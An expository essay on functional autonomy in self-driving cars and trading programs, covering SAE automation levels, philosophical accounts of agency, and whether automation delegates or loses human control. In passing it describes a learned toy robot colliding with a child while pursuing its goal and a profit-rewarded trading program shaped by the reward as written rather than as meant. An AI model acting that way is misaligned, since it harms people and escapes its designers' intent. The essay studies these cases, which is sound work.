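# Functional autonomy in self-driving cars and automated trading, and whether it weakens human control

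## What self-driving cars and trading programs do without a person

A self-driving car's software can steer, brake and pick a path through traffic without a human driver. In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets. In both cases, the software chooses and carries out actions in conditions that keep changing, and no person approves each action before it happens.

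Whether people lose control of a machine that acts without approval depends on which choices the machine makes and which ones people keep. One ordinary decision on the road and one on a stock exchange show how those choices are divided.

### One decision on the road

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist, with a parked van a little further on. The car can pass now or hold back. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published outlines of how its system handles such situations. The outlines are Waymo's account of its own product and leave out most of the engineering, but the order of the steps is common in the field.

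The first step is sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) each give a partial picture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines the three streams over time and identifies objects, so that a cluster of laser returns is labeled "cyclist". The software then predicts many possible paths for the other road users, accounting for differences in how cyclists and cars move, in a scene that can hold hundreds of objects. In this case, the important path is the one where the cyclist swings out around the van.

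In the planning stage, the software selects a trajectory, speed, lane and steering manoeuvre that fit those predictions. If the cyclist will probably swing out, the plan may be to slow down and wait. Motion control then turns the plan into movement. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* describes the fifth-generation system's acceleration and braking as smooth. By then the cyclist has moved, and the software repeats the process.

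A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together, runs alongside the fast component. It supplies "hints" about rare scenes outside the system's usual training data. Waymo (2026) reports that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own, so the fast component does the moment-to-moment driving.

Engineers call the part of driving that the machine takes over the "dynamic driving task". iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a copy of the international standard, lists its parts as steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination or when to make the trip.

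### One decision on the market

In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price, size or handling of orders with little or no human intervention. In an invented example, a program trades one company's shares, which are worth about $100 each. It first receives market data from the exchange, which show a seller offering 200 shares at $100.02 and the best buyer bidding $99.98. The program's model then uses recent trades and the prices of related shares to estimate that the price will soon be $100.06. This estimate is called the signal. Buying at $100.02 should gain 4 cents a share, so if fees are 1 cent a share, the expected profit on 200 shares is $6.

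The program writes an order to buy 200 shares at no more than $100.02. Before the order leaves the firm, separate software checks it against pre-trade limits, which people set in advance. If the firm allows the program to hold at most 5,000 shares and it already holds 4,900, the software blocks the order because it would take the holding to 5,100. An order for 100 shares would pass. If no other buyer has taken the offer by then, the exchange matches the two sides and sends a confirmation. The program records its new holding and reads the feed again. The whole process takes a fraction of a second.

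Neither cycle waits for a person. People are involved beforehand, when a passenger enters an address or a risk manager types in the figure of 5,000, and afterwards, when someone looks at what happened.

### Who must respond when the driving system fails

People usually describe how much of the driving a machine does using the six-level scale in *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call it the prevalent taxonomy today but also collect many complaints about it. The levels can be sorted fairly cleanly by who must respond when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

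| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or regulates speed | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and regulates speed | The driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives, within set conditions | A person who is ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | Drives, within set conditions | The system |
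| 5, full automation | Drives wherever a typical driver could | The system |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the driver watches the road throughout and corrects the system without waiting for an alert. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A person in a Level 3 car need not watch the road, but must take over when the system issues a request. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request to give the person time to take over.

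At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may be asleep. The car may prompt a passenger to drive, for instance where the motorway ends, but it will stop safely if nobody responds. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which you must do so only "in order to reach your destination".

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed it. The domain can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits may reflect what the technology can do, or a business decision about revenue or risk. A robotaxi that drives itself only within one city is Level 4 because its domain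 is limited, however well it drives.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car has to reach what the SAE standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Levels 4 and 5 the system does this itself, but at Level 3 the person may have to do it. The term covers outcomes ranging from a halt in the current lane to a manoeuvre onto the shoulder or a drive back to the depot, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has called it ambiguous. If a catastrophic fault disables the automated driving system altogether, a separate function of the vehicle may stop the car in its path, which SAE classes as failure mitigation rather than a minimal risk condition.

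SAE describes the levels as names for different divisions of labour and denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3, although Kim and colleagues note that people still treat them as a ranking. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they intended the system to do, so whoever is supposed to respond at that level may be unable to. For example, a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car still counts as the one ready to take over.

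### Four kinds of trading program

Trading programs differ mainly in what they choose. An execution algorithm has the narrowest job. If a fund manager decides to buy 500,000 shares, sending the whole order at once would push the price up, so the algorithm splits it into many small orders and spreads them over the day, perhaps in proportion to how heavily the share usually trades at each hour. The algorithm chooses the time, size and price of each order, but the manager decides whether to buy.

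A market-making program continually posts a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and it earns the difference when both sides trade. With quotes of $99.98 and $100.02, it earns 4 cents on each share it buys and then sells. If many people sell to the program and few buy, it is left with shares that may fall in value, so it lowers both quotes to discourage sellers and attract buyers. People choose the assets, the pricing method and the amount of risk, and the program works out the individual quotes.

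In both cases programmers may have written the trading rule themselves, but a system can also learn its rule by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, usually in a simulation or on past data, and receives a numerical reward such as profit after costs. It then adjusts its rule to make the actions that earned more become more likely. Its developers choose the reward, the data and the permitted actions, but may not be able to predict what it will do in a given market. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) cites work on this method from as far back as 2001.

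The most recent kind of trading program is the AI agent, software that plans and carries out sequences of actions, usually using a large language model (a model trained on text, like those behind chatbots). Gong divides a financial agent into four layers, which take in data, reason about them, generate a strategy, and execute it under controls. He describes one design, TradingAgents, that splits the work among separate analyst, trader and risk-management agents. On his account, agents widen the scope of automation because they may interpret the news and propose the strategy as well as place the order. He expects such agents to work mostly under supervision or within tight constraints in the near term.

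These categories overlap. A market maker can learn by trial and error how to set its quotes, and a language-model agent can hand its orders to an ordinary execution algorithm.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Self-driving cars and trading programs both have functional autonomy, the capacity to select and carry out actions in a changing environment without a person approving each one. The degree of autonomy can be judged only for a given task in a given environment. An execution algorithm has considerable autonomy over the timing of orders but none over the decision to invest. Driverless shuttles have run at airports for decades, and SAE International counts them as Level 4, but they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem, despite its lower level.

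"Automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" are easily confused. "Automatic" is best kept for a fixed response to a trigger or a set value, as when conventional cruise control holds one speed regardless of the traffic. "Automated" describes a task that a machine performs in place of a person, which is also how SAE uses the word. "Autonomous", in the functional sense, describes a machine that selects among actions as the situation changes. A robotaxi is therefore both automated and autonomous.

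Other sources use "automated" and "autonomous" less consistently. The legal scholar Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, calls functions automated when a driver supervises them and stays in active control, and a vehicle autonomous when it can make decisions without the driver's input. In a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which Kim and colleagues describe, "automated" means that the car drives but the person must resume control on request. SAE avoids "autonomous" because, it argues, the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside parties for important functions. It recommends calling systems with that dependence "cooperative" instead. SAE adds that even the most advanced systems are not self-governing, because they run on algorithms and follow users' commands.

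That last objection relies on an older meaning of "autonomy". *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, by the philosopher Prunkl, draws on a definition in which a person is autonomous when she can act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some relevant sense her own. Prunkl finds only a superficial resemblance between this and a system that operates without an operator's control. Functional autonomy implies nothing about a system's values or reasons, or about whether it has agency, the capacity to act on goals or reasons of its own.

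### Three levels of control

SAE discourages casual use of the word "control", partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest "the loss of all human authority". Human authority can exist in several places, and it helps to name them separately.

Under direct control, a person chooses or approves each action. Under supervision, a person watches the system act and can intervene. Under institutional control, a company or a regulator sets the system's goals and limits, monitors it, changes it and can withdraw it from use.

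Writers on automation often describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. A human in the loop has direct control because the machine waits for that person's decision before acting. A human on the loop only supervises, monitoring the machine with the ability to override it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can change the particular action, though an institution may still govern the system as a whole.

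| | Direct control | Supervision | Institutional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance car (Level 2) | Partly: the driver can steer or brake at any moment | Yes: the driver must watch the road | Yes: the maker sets the system's limits, and regulators oversee the maker |
| Robotaxi (Level 4) | Not over manoeuvres: the passenger chooses the destination | Limited: remote staff help when the car meets something it cannot manage | Yes: the operator sets the service area and can withdraw the fleet, and regulators can restrict it |
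| Market-making program | Not over individual quotes | Yes, over positions and losses as they build up | Yes: the firm sets limits, and exchanges and regulators impose their own |

The human's role can change within a single trip. In an example from SAE International, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A human is in the loop for that one decision, but the car still does all the driving, and a minute later it may change lanes with nobody watching. The passenger can ask it to stop, or pull an emergency lever if there is one, but may not be able to steer, because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel that a person can use.

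By the time a trader supervising a market-making program sees a quote on the screen, another program may already have traded against it. The trader can instead watch the running total of holdings and losses, and can intervene mainly by using a kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops new ones.

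## Whether acting without a human makes a system an agent

In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change, including rain that wets a road. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, but disagree on how narrow. When a robotaxi slows behind a cyclist, its functional autonomy means only that no person approved the braking. Whether the car acted as an agent depends on what else agency requires.

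### Acting for a reason

Most later accounts of agency start from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls their view the standard conception. It holds that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which at least typically means acting for a reason. For example, a woman intentionally turns on a light and so alerts a burglar she did not know was there. Alerting the burglar is also her action, although she did not intend it, because it is the same event as turning on the light, under another description. If a power surge had switched the light on instead, nobody would have acted.

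For Anscombe and Davidson, a reason combines a goal with a view of how to reach it. A woman flips a switch, for example, because she wants to see the room and believes the switch will light it. Davidson added that the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way. In his example, a climber intends to let go of the rope that holds another man, and the intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Loosening his grip is not an action, even though his state of mind caused it. Many philosophers now count intention as a separate kind of mental state that guides long-term plans and does not reduce to a belief plus a desire.

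A robotaxi has something like the desire and the belief that make up a reason. It has a destination and a prediction that the cyclist will swing out around the van. But most defenders of Davidson's theory hold that an agent must have internal states that represent the world, and must be able to use the contents of those states as premises in its reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, it is "far from obvious" that artificial systems have such states. Davidson himself was stricter, since he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which excludes dogs as well as cars.

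A simpler explanation may also be enough. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a basic mechanism that represents nothing, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would. This fits a market-making program that lowers its quotes when it holds too many shares, because a line of arithmetic accounts for everything it does. A robotaxi that tracks hundreds of objects and predicts their paths is harder to explain so briefly.

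### Governing oneself

In a more demanding tradition, a being is autonomous only if it governs itself. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law on which it acts. Later writers extended the idea from the moral law to the way a person runs her life. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, sort the modern requirements into two groups. Authenticity conditions require that a person's values and desires be her own, not the product of manipulation or oppression. Competency conditions require that she be able to examine those values, adopt goals after reflection, and see herself as entitled to do so.

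Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account is based on desires about desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she did not want one. Frankfurt counts her as a person because she can take sides among her own motives, whereas other agents simply have motives. Michael Bratman's account is based instead on lasting policies by which someone decides which of her desires count as reasons. Joseph Raz adds that a person needs worthwhile options. A man stuck in a pit, who can drink his drop of water now or later, has a choice but hardly directs his own life.

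Animals and small children fall short of all these standards and still act. The standards describe the fuller agency of mature persons, and both machines miss them by a wide margin. A robotaxi can find a way round a closed street, but it cannot consider whether carrying passengers is worth doing. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because training imposes "values" that the systems have no means of criticising. This comparison credits the machines with too much, because an oppressed person has a capacity for criticism that her upbringing has stunted, and nobody has shown that a robotaxi has any such capacity.

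### Judging by behaviour

Daniel Dennett dropped the requirement that an agent have inner states of a particular kind. On his account, people take the "intentional stance" when they predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. If the predictions succeed, the description is appropriate. A cyclist who thinks "that car wants to get past, but it has seen me" can predict the car's behavior well without knowing anything about lidar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is "no obvious obstacle" on this account to crediting artificial systems with intentional agency.

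People readily take this stance, however. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that viewers describe even simple animated figures as wanting and believing things. The ease of such talk is therefore weak evidence that a system has beliefs, and for Dennett only its predictive success counts. His opponents reply that predicting a system's behavior leaves open whether it believes anything.

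Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the question of mental states aside altogether. They give three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system meets or fails these criteria only at a "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to track, and that choice can decide the result. For example, the market-making program lowers its quotes after buying too many shares. Someone who sees only trades and quotes will notice that the program responds to the same trade differently in the morning and the afternoon. The program looks adaptable at this level, and the observer may conclude that its rule has changed. Someone who also sees its holdings and code will find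 that it follows one fixed rule throughout, so it is not adaptable at that level.

Another low threshold for agency comes from biology. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a minimal agent is a distinct entity that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. Bacteria qualify even though they don't represent any goal, because they regulate their interactions with their surroundings in ways that keep them alive, which requires a metabolism.

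### The two machines under each account

The verdicts below concern a robotaxi and an ordinary market-making program. Except in table entries that involve learning, the program follows a trading rule its programmers wrote.

| Account | What agency requires | Robotaxi | Market-making program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action (Anscombe, Davidson) | Acting for a reason; for Davidson, a belief and a desire must cause the action | Unproven: it has a destination and predictions, but philosophers dispute whether such states are desires and beliefs | No: arithmetic explains each quote without any belief or desire |
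| Self-government (Kant, Frankfurt and later writers) | Ends of one's own that one can examine and revise | No: the passenger and the company set its ends, and it cannot question them | No: the firm chooses the assets, method and risk, and the program cannot question them |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Successful prediction by treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires | Yes: "it wants to pass and has seen the cyclist" predicts its driving | Yes, but with little gain: "it wants to sell" predicts lower quotes, and the formula predicts them exactly |
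| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability at a chosen level | Depends on the level: it responds and acts unprompted, but its driving rules may change only when engineers retrain it | No, at a level that shows its fixed rule; a program that keeps learning as it trades could pass |
| Minimal agency (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Acting by a norm of one's own while maintaining oneself as a living thing does | No: driving does not produce or repair the car | No: it has no metabolism to maintain |

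The absence of human approval does not decide whether a system is an agent in any of these rows. Floridi and Sanders's autonomy criterion comes closest, but it is only one of their three conditions. A firm could remove every human check from its market-making program without changing any of the verdicts on it.

### Whose goals the machine pursues

In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Wheeler distinguishes two kinds of machine that people often conflate when they worry about autonomous machines. The first kind generates its own goals, like the imagined superintelligence whose interests diverge from humanity's. The second kind is a machine to which people cede control within some domain. Wheeler puts self-driving cars and financial management applications in this second, milder class. People can cede control to a machine without it acquiring any aims.

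Wheeler treats the difference between functional autonomy and full autonomy as a matter of degree. He borrows three measures from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: how far a system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather than from outside design, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. Craig Reynolds's simulated birds illustrate the second measure. Each bird follows three simple rules about its neighbours, and together they form a flock without a central program directing it. Wheeler argues that a fully autonomous agent would also need to be able to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in the light of evidence. A car trained on driving data arguably meets the first of Boden's measures to some degree, but it has no plan of life.

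Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that human goals are part of what makes an AI system an agent. Popa grants that AI systems can learn, operate without direct human control and set sub-goals. A robotaxi might set the sub-goal of moving into the left lane, but the goal it serves, getting a passenger across town, comes from people.

Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. An engineer could trace how the software arrived at a warning, but explaining why it errs towards caution requires mentioning the designers' aim of getting people to seek help. Similarly, arithmetic explains a market maker's lowered quote, but the program does that arithmetic because the firm wants to limit its losses.

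Popa objects to Floridi and Sanders for the same reason, since their chosen level of abstraction leaves out the designers' purposes. Deborah Johnson made a related objection in 2006. She argued that computer systems are moral entities, because people design them to work in a social setting, but not moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method of levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It also discusses the harder case of an artificial agent that changes its own programming, and whether its designer could stop being responsible for what it does.

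Popa still allows AI a minimal form of agency, using a definition from Barandiaran and colleagues. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their definition requires metabolic self-maintenance, so artificial systems lack even minimal agency under it. Popa keeps the general conditions and drops the metabolic one, which is defensible but yields a weaker notion of agency than theirs.

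More seriously, the origin of a goal does not settle whose goal it is. Children get many of their ambitions from their parents, and those ambitions become their own. Popa answers that nature and nurture together explain the goals of living things, whereas designers set an AI system's goal for their own purposes. That difference is real, but what the system can now do with the goal seems to matter more. A grown daughter can give up the career her father chose for her. A robotaxi may refuse a trip outside its operational design domain, but it does so under limits people set, and it cannot come to see taxi driving itself as a mistake. Wheeler's test of whether a system can revise its own plan captures this difference better than the goal's origin does.

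Designers can also fail to give a system the goal they intended. Popa discusses a robot toy that learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, and then collides with the child. The toy pursued the intended goal but broke a safety norm that its makers should have built in. A trading program that learns from a reward for profit could go wrong in a similar way. Popa's account identifies the people who should have foreseen the problem. It is less useful for predicting what the program will do, because the reward the designers wrote down shaped its behaviour, rather than the one they meant.

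### The case for agency by degrees

Most of the verdicts in the table assume a line between agents and everything else. Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher, see no need for one in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They describe agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees. These are representing its surroundings, its own condition and its options; directing its resources at a goal; assigning expected values to the options; choosing among them; planning and monitoring a sequence of actions; learning when an outcome differs from what it expected; and doing these things without outside intervention.

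Even very simple systems can carry out tasks. The larva of a sponge has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room and starts up when it detects dust. A grain of sand in a current might trace the same path as the larva, but the larva uses what it senses, and its own energy, to get something done. If something blocks its way, it may go round, whereas the sand only moves with the water. An explanation of the larva's path that mentions its task is therefore more informative than one that mentions only the forces.

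Evolution strengthens the argument, because agents arose from things that were not agents, presumably through many intermediate forms. If we reserve agency for beings with reasons and life-plans, we have to treat all these intermediate forms as mere mechanisms, and we can't distinguish the larva from the sand in terms of agency.

A robotaxi does rather well by these measures. It represents a busy street, compares possible manoeuvres and revises its plan several times a minute. Chai and Railton use driverless taxis to illustrate why such capacities are useful, because no passenger could specify every action a trip requires and there is no time to consult anyone in an emergency. A market-making program does less well. It assigns expected values to prices and chooses among them, but it may plan very little, and it learns only if its developers built it to.

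In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that such profiles are useful because people recognise agency by signs such as a body that moves itself, and may not notice that a system without those signs is steadily pursuing a goal at odds with theirs. His example is a video recommender that its developers trained to maximise viewing time. He rates it on eight dimensions, including high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy and very low on embodiment, though he acknowledges that the ratings are rough. By autonomy he means starting to act without a prompt, and the recommender acts only when a user turns up. The same difference in visibility exists between a robotaxi, which pedestrians can see coming, and a market-making program, which a small investor placing an order on her phone cannot see on the other side of the trade.

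Formosa and colleagues resist attributing even this modest form of agency to machine-learning systems. They argue that these systems pursue objectives fixed by their programming and data, so their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real", whereas a bacterium continually adjusts to keep itself alive. But a bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either, and it cannot give it up. Unlike the robotaxi, it has a stake in the result, because it dies if it fails, while a car that fails loses nothing of its own. This difference is a good reason to deny that the car has interests, but less clearly a reason to deny that it pursues a goal.

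Because the graded view counts even vacuum cleaners as agents, calling a system an "agent" conveys very little without its profile. Chai and Railton accept this and ask readers to keep the limits of each profile in mind. They also accept that, for now, people specify most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. Popa agrees with them on this, and who sets the goals bears more directly on human control than whether the systems are called agents.

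### Moral agency and consciousness

Formosa and colleagues distinguish agency from moral agency, which belongs to beings that can be answerable to moral requirements. Their example is a bear that takes food from a campsite. The bear acts with a purpose, but it would be unreasonable to blame it. On the standard view, which Formosa and colleagues take from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, a moral agent can deliberate rationally and understands right and wrong well enough to apply moral principles.

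Floridi and Sanders defend a much broader notion, in which morality works like a threshold on what an observer can measure. Suppose the threshold is a gap of a metre and a half between a car and any cyclist it overtakes. A car that always keeps the gap is morally good at that level of abstraction, and a single closer pass makes it evil. The car can be good or evil without having free will or mental states, or being responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders admit that this enlarges the class of moral agents, which for them can also include animals and organisations.

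The threshold is a reasonable way to judge conduct, but it doesn't test whether the car understood why the gap matters. James Moor's classification of machines, which Formosa and colleagues illustrate with toasters, is better suited to that question. A toaster that burns someone has a moral effect. A toaster with a light that warns of a hot surface is "implicitly" ethical, because its designers considered safety. An explicitly ethical machine would itself weigh moral considerations. A robotaxi that leaves room for cyclists because its developers trained it to do so is implicitly ethical, like the toaster with the warning light. Wheeler and Popa both deny that machines of this kind can bear moral responsibility, which leaves open who should bear it.

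Consciousness is a separate matter from agency. Bacteria pursue nutrients, but as far as anyone knows they experience nothing. Chai and Railton distinguish phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of pains and colours, from access consciousness, a system's ability to represent its own mental states and use them to guide what it does. They see little reason at present to attribute phenomenal consciousness to AI, although systems that model themselves might have the beginnings of access consciousness. One can therefore attribute a modest degree of agency to a robotaxi without supposing that it has experiences or deserves blame for a crash.

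### What a verdict on agency would mean for control

Functional autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. A market-making program with a fixed rule has functional autonomy, but on Davidson's account it is not an agent. A junior trader whose manager must approve every order has almost no functional autonomy at work, yet she is an agent on any of these accounts because she has beliefs, plans and ends of her own.

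Whether something is an agent also does not determine whether anyone controls it. The junior trader is an agent, yet her manager controls what she buys, while nobody controls a lorry that rolls downhill after its brakes fail, even though it is not an agent. Wheeler, following Dennett, observes that people can control even a thing that controls itself, by controlling the outside conditions it predictably responds to. A city controls drivers this way with traffic lights.

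Which accounts of agency a system satisfies affects which methods of control could work. If the intentional stance predicts a robotaxi's behaviour, a remote supervisor can use it to anticipate the car's next manoeuvre. If a machine acted for reasons in Davidson's full sense, people might change its conduct by giving it better reasons, as the manager does with the trader. Otherwise, they have to redesign the machine, restrict it or switch it off. A program that is adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense can rewrite its own trading rule and may then behave differently than it did in testing, so the firm needs continuing checks and pre-trade limits that the program cannot alter.

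Self-government would be the most serious finding because institutions control machines partly by setting their goals, which might not work on a machine that could reject those goals. Neither the robotaxi nor the market maker is close to being able to do that. Wheeler speculates that a self-governing machine might even be safer in some respects, because it could reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings and change its plans accordingly. He adds that this would work only if its plans grew out of an understanding of people and empathy for them.

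Finding that a machine has no goals of its own, however, is not very reassuring. Wheeler describes an experiment in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a few pixels in pictures of cars, too slightly for a person to see. A network that had learned to distinguish cars from other things no longer classified the altered pictures as cars. This error did not come from any goal of the network's own. A taxi company could likewise choose every goal and limit carefully and still deploy a car that fails to recognise a cyclist.

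## Two opposing views: control is delegated, or control is lost

A taxi company whose self-driving car fails to recognise a cyclist still chose that car's goals and limits. Writers who hold the delegation view conclude that people keep control of such machines and have only handed over part of the work. Writers who hold the loss-of-control view reply that people can choose every goal and limit and still lose control, because the machines act fast, are hard to understand and depend closely on one another. Neither view requires the machine to be an agent.

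### Autonomy as delegated work

On the delegation view, people decide what the machine is for, where it may work, what it must not do and when to withdraw it. The choices left to the machine, such as which lane a robotaxi takes or what prices a market-making algorithm quotes, are part of the job people gave it.

Deborah Johnson, who denies that computers are moral agents, defended a version of the view that control is delegated with Mario Verdicchio in 2017. They imagine a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on a list of criteria. Its designers can make it message the user and wait when two companies tie, or break the tie itself by choosing the company whose name comes first alphabetically, the older company, or one at random. The program that breaks ties itself is more autonomous because nobody intervenes while it runs. But people wrote the tie-break rule and decided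 that the program could apply it without the user's input.

Johnson and Verdicchio think a program must do more than run without help to be autonomous. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. The share-buying program's actions depend on the data it receives while it runs, which makes them hard to predict. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute this unpredictability to people's ignorance, usually of those inputs, and think it has firm limits. A robotic vacuum cleaner may take any path across the floor, but it won't climb the wall because it has no parts for climbing. Similarly, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot learned racial slurs from the people who wrote to it but did not learn to use internet banking.

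Johnson and Verdicchio's main complaint is about vocabulary. They distinguish the "computational artefact" (the program and its hardware) from the "AI system", which also includes the people who launch, monitor and maintain the artefact and the institutions they work in. If writers call the artefact autonomous and leave out everyone else, readers who know autonomy as a human quality will imagine something with free will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio call this omission "sociotechnical blindness". A headline saying that a driverless car "decided" to enter a closed street, for example, leaves out the engineers who trained it, the managers who chose the city and the remote staff on duty.

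*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Because a failure would have been so serious, a large team of engineers directed them closely and left some of their abilities unused. A machine's ability to act alone therefore doesn't give it the authority to do so. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people delegate authority and answer for the consequences.

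Bradshaw and colleagues call it under-reliance when people hold back a competent machine, as a company would if it kept a capable robotaxi in the depot. They call it over-trust when people let a machine run beyond its competence, as the company would if it sent the car out in snow it could not handle. In both cases the error lies with the people who set the terms. Bradshaw and colleagues also deny that anything is autonomous without qualification. A thermostat works well unattended in a house but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Even a member of the US Navy's special forces, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends on his team and on the wider mission.

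### Shneiderman's two dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) argues that people have long been wrong to assume that every gain in automation brings an equal loss of human control. If that assumption were true, delegating control would always mean losing it. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. A single scale of this kind has no place for a machine that is both highly automated and closely controlled by its user. Shneiderman criticises SAE's levels of driving automation for the same reason.

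His alternative treats the amount of automation and the amount of human control as separate dimensions, which gives four combinations. He illustrates them with everyday objects and with four designs for a pain-relief device for hospital patients.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | A bicycle or a piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses too close together. | A digital camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, software works out a safe dose, and a hospital centre monitors the devices. |
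| Low human control | A clock, a mousetrap or a land mine. A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | An airbag or a pacemaker. The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors. |

The camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to change the focus. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for this combination of automation and user control. He makes exceptions for airbags and pacemakers, which must act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and for activities such as playing the piano, which people want to do themselves.

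Too much automation and too much human control can both be deadly. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, some of which automatic guards can prevent. For example, a jet's reverse thrust works only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates Shneiderman's scheme, calls the two dangers over-automation and over-control. In trading, a pre-trade limit that blocks a human trader's typing error is a similar guard against over-control.

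Shneiderman's scheme gives the delegation view less support than it first seems to. He shows that automation and human control can rise together, and counts the lift as a success because the passenger chooses a floor, sees the button light up and watches the display. Yet he judged that the self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation and inadequate human control, although their passengers also choose where to go. The difference appears to lie in the surroundings, since lift shafts are standardised, while streets have snow, building works, vandals and police officers waving traffic through. Shneiderman hopes that by 2040 cars will combine high automation with high control, with regional centres supervising thousands of them as air-traffic controllers supervise planes.

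Shneiderman's "human control" also combines the powers of different people. In the most advanced pain-relief design, the patient decides when to request a dose, the hospital centre supervises, and the institution uses the records to improve the next model. A design could therefore rate highly on human control even if the person it affects most had very little. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and automation, and without them a system's place in the scheme is a matter of judgement.

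### Losing control without anyone taking it

On the loss-of-control view, people can lose control of a trading program if it acts before its supervisor understands what is happening. This can happen even if the program has no aims of its own, just as a driver can lose control of a lorry when its brakes fail.

Speed is the most obvious reason control is lost. Because a driverless car cannot consult anyone in an emergency, Chai and Railton conclude that its autonomy brings "a reduction of human control or oversight". They also list financial trading among the fields where poorly designed or supervised agents could do serious harm.

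Even with plenty of time, a person may not understand a system well enough to know what to do. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that systems which derive their decisions from data are often opaque, and that opacity and speed together make direct supervision impossible. That claim is too general, since a remote assistant can supervise a robotaxi that has stopped and is waiting for advice. It is more plausible for a car in the middle of a swerve. Chai and Railton add that we are much worse at predicting the behaviour of AI agents than that of other people, who share our evolved inclination to cooperate.

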